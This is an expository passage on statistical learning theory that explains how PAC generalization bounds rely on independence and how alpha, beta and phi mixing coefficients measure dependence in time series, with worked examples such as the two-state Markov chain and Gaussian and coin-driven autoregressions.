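# Generalization bounds for dependent data under beta-mixing

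## PAC guarantees and what they need from independence

A generalization bound is a mathematical guarantee that a predictor fitted to past data will do about as well on new data. The standard form is the probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, from a framework Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. Under this guarantee, with high probability over the draw of the training sample, the predictor's true error is within a given margin of its error on that sample. The usual proofs assume that observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), like repeated throws of one die. Interest rates and hourly temperatures violate this assumption because each value depends on earlier ones. In 1997 the control theorist Mathukumalli Vidyasagar still listed extending learning theory to such data as a major open problem.

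### Risk and its estimate

Write $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ for the observations. Each one usually holds an input and the value to predict, say the morning's pressure readings and whether it rained that afternoon. A loss function scores a predictor on one observation with a number between 0 and $M$. For a classifier the usual loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. It saves notation to attach the loss to the predictor, so let $f(z)$ be a predictor's loss on the observation $z$, and let $\mathcal F$ be the class of all these functions, one for each predictor under consideration. The risk is the expected loss on a fresh observation, and the empirical risk is the average loss on the training sample:

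$$R(f) = \mathbb E[f(Z)], \qquad \hat R_n(f) = \frac1n \sum_{t=1}^n f(Z_t).$$

Anyone with the data can compute the second, but it is the first that matters. A PAC guarantee ties them together. For every margin $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$ there is a sample size beyond which

$$\Pr\Big( \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \big| \hat R_n(f) - R(f) \big| \ge \varepsilon \Big) \le \delta .$$

*Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (Shalizi and Kontorovich, 2013) describes this as a finite-sample uniform law of large numbers. The supremum makes it uniform, which is needed because a learner chooses $f$ after looking at the data, whereas the ordinary law of large numbers concerns one function fixed in advance. For example, if a thousand predictors label at random and are tested on ten fair-coin labels, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62%. That predictor's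 empirical risk is 0, but its risk is 1/2.

Uniform control avoids this problem. If the empirical risk of every predictor in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of its true risk, then the predictor with the smallest empirical risk has a true risk within $2\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. One $\varepsilon$ accounts for the error in its own estimate, and the other for the error in the best predictor's estimate.

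### The bound for independent observations

How large the margin must be depends on how flexible the class is. Rademacher complexity measures flexibility by asking how well the class can match pure noise. Let $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$ be independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability 1/2, and set

$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F) = \mathbb E\Big[ \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \frac1n \sum_{t=1}^n \sigma_t f(Z_t) \Big].$$

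A class with a single function has complexity 0. At the other extreme, a class of 0–1 losses rich enough to produce every pattern of errors on the sample can put a 1 wherever the sign is positive and a 0 elsewhere, which gives a complexity of 1/2. For i.i.d. observations, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ satisfies

$$R(f) \le \hat R_n(f) + 2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F) + M \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

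For the all-patterns class, the middle term is already 1, the largest possible loss, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. For a single predictor with $M = 1$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the total margin is 0.012.

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) proved bounds of this form in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*. They include the factor 2 in the definition of the complexity, as do several later works on dependent data, so constants in different theorems may not be directly comparable. One can also replace $\mathfrak R_n$ with its empirical version, which averages over the signs only and can be computed from the data, but this makes the last term somewhat larger. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives a current account.

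In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) stated and proved a two-sided version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their statement assumes that observations are independent by taking the sample's distribution to be a product measure, meaning that the probabilities of separate observations multiply. Some steps of the proof may not need this assumption.

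### Where the proof uses independence

The proof bounds the random quantity $\Phi = \sup_f \big(R(f) - \hat R_n(f)\big)$, the largest amount by which empirical risk understates risk for any function in the class. It first shows that $\Phi$ is close to its mean, and then bounds the mean.

The tool for the first step is McDiarmid's bounded-difference inequality. Suppose that replacing the $t$-th observation, with the rest held fixed, changes $\Phi$ by at most $c_t$. Then, for independent observations,

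$$\Pr\big(\Phi - \mathbb E\Phi \ge s\big) \le \exp\Big( \frac{-2s^2}{\sum_t c_t^2} \Big).$$

Here each observation has weight $1/n$ in the average, so $c_t = M/n$, and setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives the last term of the bound. To prove the inequality, we reveal the observations one at a time and track the conditional expectation of $\Phi$. Each step relies on independence. Learning $Z_t$ fixes one argument of $\Phi$, and when the observations are independent it doesn't change the distribution of the later ones, so the expectation moves by at most $M/n$. Under dependence, learning $Z_t$ also changes the distribution of $Z_{t+1}, Z_{t+2}$ and so on, so the expectation can move much further.

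The second step is symmetrization. Imagine a second sample $Z'_1, \dots, Z'_n$, the ghost sample, with the same distribution as the first and independent of it. Nobody has to collect it. The risk $R(f)$ equals the expected average of $f$ over the ghost sample, and taking that expectation outside the supremum can only make the result larger, so

$$\mathbb E\Phi \le \mathbb E \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \frac1n \sum_{t=1}^n \big( f(Z'_t) - f(Z_t) \big).$$

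Exchanging $Z_t$ with $Z'_t$ flips the sign of the $t$-th difference. When all $2n$ observations are independent and share one distribution, making this exchange at any set of positions leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so multiplying the differences by random signs $\sigma_t$ does not change the expectation. Splitting the supremum in two then bounds the expectation by $2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$.

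Exchanging values between the sample and the ghost sample requires independence between positions within the sample as well as between the two samples. Even if a time series had an independent ghost copy, exchanging only the values at position 3 would put a value from one history into the other, and the resulting series would generally have a different distribution. McDonald and Shalizi (2011) make this point about forecasting in *Rademacher Complexity of Stationary Sequences*, where they note that an independent copy of the series does not have the symmetry that the proof requires. *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, by Mohri and Rostamizadeh, identifies two obstacles, McDiarmid's inequality and the bound on the mean, and overcomes both with the independent-block method, which exchanges whole blocks of the series instead of single observations.

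Symmetrization also allows the use of older measures of complexity. As *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains, once the ghost sample has replaced the risk, two functions that agree on all $2n$ points count as one, so even an infinite class of two-valued classifiers counts as at most $2^{2n}$ functions. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of such a class is the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. For a class of VC dimension $d$, the complexity term is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$. For real-valued functions, a common substitute is the covering number, the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within a chosen distance of one of them.

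### What stationarity leaves open

Learning from past data requires something to stay constant over time. The process is usually assumed to be stationary, meaning that for every $m$, the joint distribution of $(Z_t, \dots, Z_{t+m})$ is the same for every starting time $t$. The observations then share one distribution, so the risk is well defined and the expected empirical risk of a fixed predictor equals its risk, but the observations can still depend on each other arbitrarily strongly.

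Dependence needs a measure of its own, and the basic ingredient is total variation distance. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event, $\sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$. It is 0 when they coincide and 1 when a single event can tell them apart with certainty. (Some authors use twice this quantity.)

Kontorovich and Ramanan (2008), in *Concentration inequalities for dependent random variables via the martingale method*, use it to put a number on the damage to McDiarmid's argument, for observations with countably many possible values. Take two pasts that agree up to time $i-1$ and differ at time $i$, and let $\bar\eta_{ij}$ be the largest total variation distance that this one difference can produce between the distributions of $(Z_j, \dots, Z_n)$. Then revealing $Z_i$ moves the expectation of $\Phi$ by at most

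$$\frac Mn \Big( 1 + \sum_{j > i} \bar\eta_{ij} \Big).$$

Under independence every $\bar\eta_{ij}$ is 0 and the old $M/n$ comes back.

### The copy process

The extreme case is a process that tosses a fair coin once and repeats the result forever, so the sequence is either 0, 0, 0, … or 1, 1, 1, …, each with probability 1/2. Shalizi and Kontorovich use this mixture as an example of dependence that never fades. The process is stationary because every stretch of a given length has the same distribution wherever it starts.

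Suppose a fair coin is flipped once, all $n$ labels in the sample equal the result, and the predictor always answers 0. A fresh label is 1 with probability 1/2, so the risk is 1/2. The empirical risk is 0 if the coin came up 0 and 1 if it came up 1, so its average is correct but it always differs from the risk by 1/2, however large $n$ is. At $n = 10{,}000$, the i.i.d. bound for one predictor would put the risk at most 0.012 above the empirical risk, with a 5% chance of failure. Here the bound fails whenever the coin shows 0, which has probability 1/2.

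Both steps of the proof fail for this process. The first observation determines all the others, so every $\bar\eta_{1j}$ equals 1 and the bound on the effect of revealing the first observation grows from $M/n$ to $M$. And if the sample is 1, 1, 1, 1 and the ghost sample is 0, 0, 0, 0, swapping their third entries turns the sample into 1, 1, 0, 1, which the process cannot produce.

Shalizi and Kontorovich argue that a learner should care about the sequence it is actually in, not about an average over sequences it will never meet. For the copy process, this is a reasonable objection to using 1/2 as the target, since on the all-zeros path the long-run loss is 0 and the empirical risk is exactly right. But the empirical risk can be misleading even when the long-run loss and the expected loss are equal. Suppose the label switches at each step with some small probability $p$ and otherwise repeats.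 The process is now ergodic, which implies that the time average of any function with a finite mean converges to its expectation, so both targets are 1/2. Yet with $p$ equal to one in a million, a sample of 10,000 labels is constant with probability 0.99, and the empirical risk is then 0 or 1, as before.

Ergodic processes can converge arbitrarily slowly. *Learning from dependent observations* (2007) contains a theorem that no learning method is consistent for all stationary ergodic processes, meaning that no method's risk approaches the best attainable risk for every such process. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how fast dependence decays.

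### Partial dependence and the effective sample size

The switching label is a convenient case to work out, because one parameter carries it from independence to the copy process. Labels $k$ steps apart have correlation $\varphi^k$ with $\varphi = 1 - 2p$, and so do the losses of the constant predictor. The same correlations arise in the first-order autoregressive model, where each value is $\varphi$ times the last plus fresh noise. Write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of a single loss. The variance of the mean is the sum of all $n^2$ covariances divided by $n^2$, and since $n - k$ pairs of observations lie $k$ steps apart,

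$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_n) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \Big[ 1 + 2 \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \Big(1 - \frac kn\Big) \varphi^k \Big] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \cdot \frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi} .$$

The approximation drops the factor $1 - k/n$, which is harmless when correlations die out well within the sample, and sums the geometric series to $\varphi/(1-\varphi)$. With independent observations the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. The dependent sample is thus as accurate as

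$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\, \frac{1-\varphi}{1+\varphi}$$

independent ones, and this is its effective sample size. For the switching label the formula equals $np/(1-p)$, very nearly the expected number of switches. That makes sense, since a long run of identical labels is hardly more informative than one label.

The table compares the approximation with the exact value, computed from the finite-sample variance in *T-statistic for Autoregressive process* (2018). The last column gives the standard deviation of the empirical risk around the true risk of 1/2.

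| φ | n | n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) | Exact effective size | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 52.6 | 53.1 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 526.3 | 526.8 | 0.022 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 0.212 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 0.070 |

At $\varphi = 0.9$, 19 observations provide as much information as one independent observation, and at $\varphi = 0.99$, it takes 199. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011) explain in *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models* that a new value adds less information when past values already partly predict it.

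Zięba (2010), in *Effective number of observations and unbiased estimators of variance for autocorrelated data*, traces the variance formula back to 1935 and works out its limits. When all the correlations tend to 1, the effective size tends to 1, as in the copy process. Negative correlations can raise it above $n$. If a continuous signal has correlation $e^{-\tau/T_0}$ at time lag $\tau$, a record of length $T$ is worth at most about $T/(2T_0)$ independent readings, however fast it is sampled. In one of Zięba's examples, a record of 286 seconds with $T_0$ = 239 milliseconds is worth at most about 598 independent readings.

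The correction is commonly used. *Lunar regolith effects on low-frequency antennas for Dark Ages 21-cm measurements* (2026) applies it to Apollo 17 data, with the correlations estimated from residuals. Defining the spacing between independent samples as the lag at which correlation first falls below $1/e$ would overstate the number of independent samples in strongly correlated data by about a factor of two.

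For one predictor fixed in advance, correlations are enough to bound the error. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $\sigma^2/(n_{\text{eff}}\,\varepsilon^2)$, which is about 12% for $\varphi = 0.99$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. But the effective sample size depends on the function being averaged, and a class has many functions. For example, a process might choose a magnitude $A$ once, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and then emit $Z_t = A$ or $-A$ by a fresh coin toss at each step. The values $Z_t$ are uncorrelated at every lag, so the effective sample size for their mean is the full $n$. But a predictor that always outputs 0 has squared loss $A^2$ at every step, so its risk is 2.5 while its empirical risk is 1 or 4, however large $n$ is. The effective sample size for this loss is 1, which the correlations between the observations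 do not reveal.

Controlling a single sample mean is easy, but controlling the means of a whole class of functions uniformly requires a stronger measure of dependence than correlation. The measure must bound how much the past can change the probability of any future event, as mixing coefficients based on total variation distance do.

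## Measuring dependence over time with mixing coefficients

The α, β and φ mixing coefficients measure how strongly the past and the future of a process depend on each other across a gap of $k$ steps. All three are stricter than correlations because they compare probabilities of events, and any fact about the observations counts as an event, including facts about their squares or hundredth digits.

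Take a stationary process that runs over all integer times. Let $A$ be a past event, meaning one that the observations up to time 0 settle, and let $B$ be a future event, one that the observations from time $k$ onwards settle. Then

$$\alpha(k) = \sup_{A,\,B} \big| \Pr(A \cap B) - \Pr(A)\Pr(B) \big|, \qquad \varphi(k) = \sup_{A,\,B:\ \Pr(A)>0} \big| \Pr(B \mid A) - \Pr(B) \big|,$$

$$\beta(k) = \sup\, \frac12 \sum_i \sum_j \big| \Pr(A_i \cap B_j) - \Pr(A_i)\Pr(B_j) \big| .$$

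The supremum for β is taken over all pairs of finite lists, one of past events $A_1, A_2, \dots$ and one of future events, where exactly one event in each list occurs. β therefore sums the discrepancies over every pair of events formed from the two lists, whereas α uses only one pair at a time. The φ coefficient is the largest change in the probability of a future event that results from conditioning on a past event, however rare.

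A process is α-mixing, β-mixing or φ-mixing when the corresponding coefficient tends to 0 as $k$ grows. Bradley (2005), in *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions. A Survey and Some Open Questions*, traces α to Rosenblatt, φ to Ibragimov, and β to Volkonskii and Rozanov, who credited Kolmogorov. The older names "absolute regularity" for β-mixing and "strong mixing" for α-mixing are still in use, although α-mixing is the weakest of the three conditions.

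### Why 2α ≤ β ≤ φ

The ordering takes only a few lines to prove. For the left inequality, pick any $A$ and $B$ and use the two-event lists "$A$ or not $A$" and "$B$ or not $B$". All four terms of the double sum then have the same absolute value, because, for instance,

$$\Pr(A \cap B^c) - \Pr(A)\Pr(B^c) = -\big[\Pr(A \cap B) - \Pr(A)\Pr(B)\big].$$

Half the sum of the four equal terms is twice any one of them, so β is at least twice the discrepancy for any pair of events, and therefore at least $2\alpha$.

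For the right inequality, rewrite the double sum as

$$\sum_i \Pr(A_i) \cdot \frac12 \sum_j \big| \Pr(B_j \mid A_i) - \Pr(B_j) \big| .$$

For each $i$, the inner half-sum equals the amount by which conditioning on $A_i$ raises the probability of one future event, the union of those $B_j$ that $A_i$ makes more likely. This increase is at most φ. The weights $\Pr(A_i)$ add up to 1, so the weighted average of these increases is also at most φ.

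Bradley also states that α never exceeds 1/4, while β and φ can reach 1. For the copy process with a fair coin, α = 1/4 and β = φ = 1/2 at every gap. If the copied value is instead uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, β and φ rise to 1, but α stays at 1/4.

### Equivalent forms of β, and some misprints

The rewriting above shows what β is. As the lists of events get finer, the double sum becomes an average over pasts of a total variation distance, and it also becomes the total variation distance between two joint laws:

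$$\beta(k) = \mathbb E\Big[ \sup_B \big| \Pr(B \mid \text{past}) - \Pr(B) \big| \Big] = \big\| P_{\text{past, future}} - P_{\text{past}} \otimes P_{\text{future}} \big\|_{TV} .$$

Here $P_{\text{past}} \otimes P_{\text{future}}$ is the law the pair would have if past and future were independent. *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms* (2011) takes this second form from Doukhan and calls it the most intuitive of the many equivalent definitions. The first form shows that β differs from φ by averaging over pasts instead of taking the worst one. Bradley gives a similar version: a stationary process is β-mixing when, for every ε > 0, a long enough gap makes all shifts in future probabilities smaller than ε, once we exclude a set of pasts with total probability at most ε.

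For a Markov chain, whose future depends on its past only through the present state, the pair $(X_0, X_k)$ carries all the dependence. Write $P^k(x, \cdot)$ for the distribution of the state $k$ steps after $x$, and π for the stationary distribution. Davydov showed in 1973 that β is the average distance to stationarity:

$$\beta(k) = \int \big\| P^k(x, \cdot) - \pi \big\|_{TV}\, \pi(dx) .$$

Published definitions of mixing coefficients need checking. *Uniform Error Bounds for Quantized Dynamical Models* (Metakalard, Lauer and colleagues, 2026) defines β(k) as the supremum of $|\Pr(A \cap B) - \Pr(A)\Pr(B)|$, which is α. The paper's error bound for dependent data subtracts a multiple of β from the allowed failure probability. Since α is at most half of β, using it instead would subtract too little. The numerical example relies on an estimation method designed for the true β, so the mistake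 may affect only the formula.

Factors of two in the definition of β cause more confusion. Meitz and Saikkonen (2019), in *Subgeometric ergodicity and β-mixing*, use a total variation norm twice as large as the one here and put 1/2 in front of the integral, which gives the same β. They warn that Davydov's own definition of β contains an extra factor of 2. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles* (2012) omits the 1/2, which is right only if the norm is the largest difference in probability. *Stability Bound for Stationary Phi-mixing and Beta-mixing Processes* (2008) writes β as an expectation over past events, which makes sense only as an average over the pasts that actually occur. The uniform copy process is a convenient test for any formula because its β is 1 and its α is 1/4. A formula for β with a stray factor of two gives 2 or 1/2 instead.

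### The symmetric two-state chain

The switching label from the previous section flips with probability $p$ at each step. Its correlation parameter was called φ there, but φ is now a mixing coefficient, so this section uses λ = 1 − 2p instead.

Code the two states as +1 and −1. Each step multiplies the state by an independent sign with mean $1 - 2p = \lambda$, so the product of $k$ such signs has mean $\lambda^k$. The chain is therefore in its starting state after $k$ steps with probability $(1 + \lambda^k)/2$ and in the other with probability $(1 - \lambda^k)/2$. The stationary distribution gives 1/2 to each. From either start the total variation distance is $\frac12|\lambda|^k$, and since the average and the worst case coincide,

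$$\beta(k) = \varphi(k) = \tfrac12 |\lambda|^k .$$

For α, let $A$ and $B$ be the events that the chain is in state +1 at times 0 and $k$. The discrepancy is $\frac12 \cdot \frac{1+\lambda^k}{2} - \frac14 = \frac14\lambda^k$, and no other pair of events gives a larger absolute value, so $\alpha(k) = \frac14|\lambda|^k$. Both inequalities in the ordering are equalities for this chain.

| Gap k | β, λ = 0.9 | α, λ = 0.9 | β, λ = 0.99 | α, λ = 0.99 |
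|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.225 | 0.495 | 0.248 |
| 10 | 0.174 | 0.087 | 0.452 | 0.226 |
| 50 | 0.0026 | 0.0013 | 0.303 | 0.151 |
| 100 | 0.000013 | 0.0000066 | 0.183 | 0.092 |
| 500 | 7 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0033 | 0.0016 |

### Mixing time

The mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$ of a Markov chain is the first $k$ at which $\|P^k(x,\cdot) - \pi\|_{TV}$ is at most 1/4 for every starting state $x$. For the two-state chain, it is 7 steps at λ = 0.9 and 69 at λ = 0.99. Observations one mixing time apart cannot be treated as independent, because β is still about 1/4 at that separation. At λ = 0.99, β takes 1,077 steps to fall below 0.00001.

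The threshold 1/4 is a convention, and a harmless one, because the worst-case distance shrinks by a constant factor over each further mixing time. Wolfer and Alquier (2024), in *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time*, give the resulting bound

$$\beta(k) \le 2 \exp\Big( -\frac{k \ln 2}{t_{\text{mix}}} \Big).$$

At λ = 0.9 and $k = 50$ the right-hand side is 0.014, about five times the true value.

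The bound can be far looser than that, because the mixing time depends on the worst starting state, while β averages over starting states. Suppose a two-state chain enters a rare state with probability 0.0001 per step and leaves it with probability 0.0099, so it spends 1% of its time there. From the rare state, the distance to stationarity is $0.99 \times 0.99^k$, which takes 389 steps to fall to 0.02. But β(k) is $0.0198 \times 0.99^k$, which is below 0.02 after a single step. Wolfer and Alquier prove that the ratio between the two times can be arbitrarily large, even with two states.

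Even when β is small at one gap, it can still fall slowly afterward. In the same example, reducing β from 0.02 to 0.0001 takes more than 500 further steps. For this reason, *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time* (Judd and Esposito, 2026) always states the threshold when referring to the time at which β becomes small.

### Geometric and algebraic rates

Finite-sample guarantees require a bound on how fast $\beta(k)$ decays. Mixing is geometric if $\beta(k) \le C e^{-ck}$ for some positive constants $C$ and $c$, and algebraic if $\beta(k) \le C k^{-r}$ for some positive constants $C$ and $r$.

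A stationary Markov chain is geometrically ergodic if its distance to stationarity $k$ steps after starting from $x$ is at most $C(x)e^{-ck}$, where the constant $C(x)$ may depend on the starting state. According to Bradley's survey, this holds exactly when β(k) decays at least exponentially. Consider a walk on the positive integers that moves down with probability 0.5, stays put with probability 0.3 and moves up with probability 0.2, except that at 1 it always moves up. By a formula that Wolfer and Alquier quote, it converges to stationarity geometrically, at a rate of about 0.93 per step. The walk drifts down by 0.3 per step, so from a start at a million it needs about 3.3 million steps to come down. So no single mixing time covers all starting states, and φ(k) = 1 for every $k$. But the stationary distribution gives such distant starts almost no weight, and β(k) still decays geometrically.

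Proofs of such rates often use a drift condition, which involves a function $V \ge 1$ that grows as the chain moves away from some central region. For irreducible and aperiodic chains, Meitz and Saikkonen relate the speed at which $V$ falls to the decay of β. (A chain is irreducible if it can reach every set to which π gives positive probability, and aperiodic if it does not cycle through separate groups of states in a fixed order.) If, outside the central region, one step lowers $V$ on average by an amount proportional to $V$, mixing is geometric. If the average drop is only proportional to $V^\kappa$ with κ between 0 and 1, the method gives an algebraic rate with $r = \kappa/(1-\kappa)$, which is 1 for κ = 1/2 and 9 for κ = 0.9.

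Algebraic rates arise in quite simple models. Wolfer and Alquier describe another walk on the positive integers, whose pull towards 1 weakens the farther the walk is from 1. Its distance to stationarity and β both fall only like $1/\sqrt k$, up to logarithms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, β takes about 10,000 steps to reach 0.01.

### Harder cases

**Finite memory.** Let each observation be the list of the last $m$ tosses of a fair coin. Observations $m$ or more steps apart have no toss in common, so β(k) = 0 from $k = m$ onwards. At shorter gaps they share $m - k$ tosses, and

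$$\beta(k) = 1 - 2^{-(m-k)} .$$

With $m = 10$, β is 0.998 at gap 1, 0.969 at gap 5, 0.5 at gap 9, and 0 at gap 10. Judd and Esposito use a variant in which each new entry is slightly correlated with the one it replaces. In this variant, β stays at or above 1/2 until every entry has been replaced, then drops to a small value that the correlation determines. β can therefore stay near its maximum for a long time and then quickly become negligible, a pattern that no exponential curve describes well.

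A stable autoregression with Gaussian noise has the form $X_t = \theta X_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, where $|\theta| < 1$ and the $\varepsilon_t$ are independent Gaussian variables. Meitz and Saikkonen cite a theorem of Chan and colleagues which implies that this process is geometrically ergodic, as are many versions with different coefficients in different regions. The theorem requires the noise to have a finite mean absolute value and a density that is positive everywhere.

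For the simple Gaussian case we can find β almost by hand. After rescaling to unit variance, $X_0$ and $X_k$ are Gaussian with correlation $\theta^k$. When that correlation is small, the ratio of their joint density to the product of their separate densities is about $1 + \theta^k xy$. Total variation is half the average of the absolute deviation of this ratio from 1, and a standard Gaussian variable has mean absolute value $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so

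$$\beta(k) \approx \tfrac12 |\theta|^k \cdot \tfrac2\pi = \frac{|\theta|^k}{\pi} .$$

At θ = 0.9 and $k = 50$ this is 0.0016. But φ(k) = 1 for every $k$ unless θ = 0. If $X_0$ lies 10,000 standard deviations above its mean, the expected value of $X_{50}$ is still about 52 standard deviations above it, and such a start has a tiny but positive probability. So this model, one of the most common in time series analysis, is geometrically β-mixing but not φ-mixing.

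**Periodic chains.** With $p = 1$ the two-state chain alternates, and if its first state is random, β(k) = 1/2 at every gap. More generally, Bradley reports that β(k) tends to $1 - 1/s$ for an irreducible stationary chain of period $s$. For a cycle of twelve months with a random starting month, this limit is 11/12. Such dependence need not harm estimation. For example, the average of the alternating labels over an even number of steps equals their true mean.

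Let $X_t = (X_{t-1} + c_t)/2$ be an autoregression in which each $c_t$ is a fresh fair coin toss, 0 or 1. Each step shifts the binary digits of $X_{t-1}$ one place to the right and inserts the new toss as the first digit after the binary point. The stationary distribution is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The correlation between $X_0$ and $X_k$ is $2^{-k}$, so by this measure dependence fades quickly.

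But $\beta(k) = 1$ for every $k$, as Comte, Dedecker and Taupin note in *Adaptive density deconvolution with dependent inputs*. From a known start $x$, the chain can be at only $2^k$ points after $k$ steps, and the uniform distribution gives any finite set of points probability 0. The total variation distance between the chain's distribution after $k$ steps and the uniform distribution is therefore 1 for every $x$, so Davydov's formula gives $\beta(k) = 1$. Equivalently, the present value determines the whole past, because deleting the first $k$ digits of $X_k$ leaves $X_0$.

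The process is not even α-mixing. The event $X_0 \le 1/2$ is both a past and a future event, so α(k) ≥ 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, which is the largest value α can take. *Self-Normalized Inequalities for Time Series with Sample Variance Only* (2025) gives this argument, which goes back to Andrews in 1984. *Finite sample properties of parametric MMD estimation* (2019) states a lower bound of 1/4 for β, which is correct but far below the true value. The example also refutes a statement by Metakalard and colleagues that stable linear systems are geometrically β-mixing for any i.i.d. noise. Geometric β-mixing depends on the noise distribution, and adding a Gaussian term of any size to each toss restores it.

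Rounding has the same effect. If an instrument records only the first 53 binary digits of $X_t$, each reading is the list of the last 53 tosses, which is the finite-memory case. The β of these readings is at least 1/2 for gaps up to 52 and 0 for larger gaps.

### Mixing and ergodicity

Ergodicity requires only that time averages converge to expectations. Mixing in the ergodic-theory sense is stronger and requires that, for any fixed events $A$ and $B$, the probability that $A$ occurs now and $B$ occurs $k$ steps later tends to the product of their probabilities as $k$ grows. The speed of convergence may differ from pair to pair, whereas α-mixing requires one speed for all pairs. In the table, λ and θ are strictly between 0 and 1, and the values for the Gaussian autoregression are approximations for large $k$.

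| Process | Ergodic | Mixing for fixed events | α(k) | β(k) | φ(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied fair coin | no | no | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Alternating labels, random start | yes | no | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coin-driven autoregression | yes | yes | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian autoregression | yes | yes | $\theta^k/2\pi$ | $\theta^k/\pi$ | 1 |
| Two-state chain | yes | yes | $\lambda^k/4$ | $\lambda^k/2$ | $\lambda^k/2$ |

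The value 1 for the coin-driven process is an instance of a theorem Bradley cites. If a stationary process mixes in the ergodic-theory sense, β(k) either tends to 0 or equals 1 at every gap k. Intermediate limits such as 1/2 occur only when the process does not mix in that sense.

Knowing that β converges to 0 is still not enough for a guarantee at a given sample size. On a countable set of states, every stationary, irreducible and aperiodic chain is β-mixing, but Wolfer and Alquier note that β can decay arbitrarily slowly. Even a geometric rate may be too slow to help. The label that switches with probability one in a million is geometrically mixing, but its mixing time is about 347,000 steps, and its β is still 0.49 at a gap of 10,000 steps.

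### Why learning theory uses β

Requiring φ-mixing would exclude the Gaussian autoregression. φ-mixing holds under stronger conditions, for example when, from every state, the density of the next state relative to π is at least some $c > 0$. Each step then amounts to a fresh draw from π with probability $c$, so φ(k) ≤ $(1-c)^k$. *Online Regularized Learning Algorithms in RKHS with β- and φ-Mixing Sequences* (2025) cites a result of this kind for Markov chains built from copulas, functions that describe dependence separately from the marginal distributions. φ is also inconvenient because it depends on the direction of time. Rosenblatt constructed φ-mixing chains that are no longer φ-mixing when run backwards.

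The α coefficient has the opposite defect. To prove a generalization bound, we have to control a function of the whole sample, the largest gap between risk and empirical risk over the class. If we treat separated stretches of data as independent, we replace their joint law with a product law, and we have to bound how much this changes the function's expectation. For a function with values between 0 and $M$, the change is at most $M$ times the total variation distance between the two laws, and hence at most $M\beta(k)$ for one pair of stretches, but there is no comparable bound in terms of α.

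Two variables $X$ and $Y$, each uniform on $N$ values, illustrate the difference. Suppose half of the $N^2$ combinations are forbidden and the others have double the probability they would have under independence, with half of each row and column in the table of combinations allowed. The event "this combination is allowed" has probability 1 under the joint law and 1/2 under independence, so β = 1/2. But α depends only on events of the form "$X$ is in this set and $Y$ is in that set", which are rectangles in the table. If the pattern is well scrambled, any large rectangle contains nearly as many forbidden combinations as allowed ones. With a pattern built from a Hadamard matrix, a square array of +1s and −1s with mutually orthogonal rows, α is below 0.008 at $N$ = 32,768, while β is still 1/2.

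Of the three conditions, β-mixing is therefore the weakest that permits the block argument. *Estimating β-mixing coefficients* (2011) quotes Vidyasagar's description of it as "just right" for extending i.i.d. results to dependent data. Some results need only α-mixing. McDonald and colleagues mention one by Steinwart and Christmann for regularized learning methods, with rates for support vector machines close to the best i.i.d. rates.

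### Weaker notions that admit the coin example

The coin-driven process fails every test above because the coefficients include events that depend on arbitrarily fine digits. Weaker coefficients use fewer events or functions. *Criteria for Borel-Cantelli lemmas with applications to Markov chains and dynamical systems* (2019) uses only the half-line events $X_k \le t$. Given the starting value, the coin-driven process is equally likely to take any of $2^k$ evenly spaced values at step $k$, so the conditional probability of $X_k \le t$ differs from $t$ by at most $2^{-k}$. The half-line version of β is therefore at most $2^{-k}$ instead of 1. According to *Self-Normalized Inequalities for Time Series with Sample Variance Only*, coefficients of this type are hard to extend to several dimensions.

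The τ coefficient of Dedecker and Prieur extends more easily. It replaces events with functions $h$ that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that $h(x)$ and $h(y)$ never differ by more than the distance between $x$ and $y$. For a single future observation,

$$\tau(k) = \mathbb E\Big[ \sup_{h\ \text{1-Lipschitz}} \big| \mathbb E[h(X_k) \mid \text{past}] - \mathbb E[h(X_k)] \big| \Big].$$

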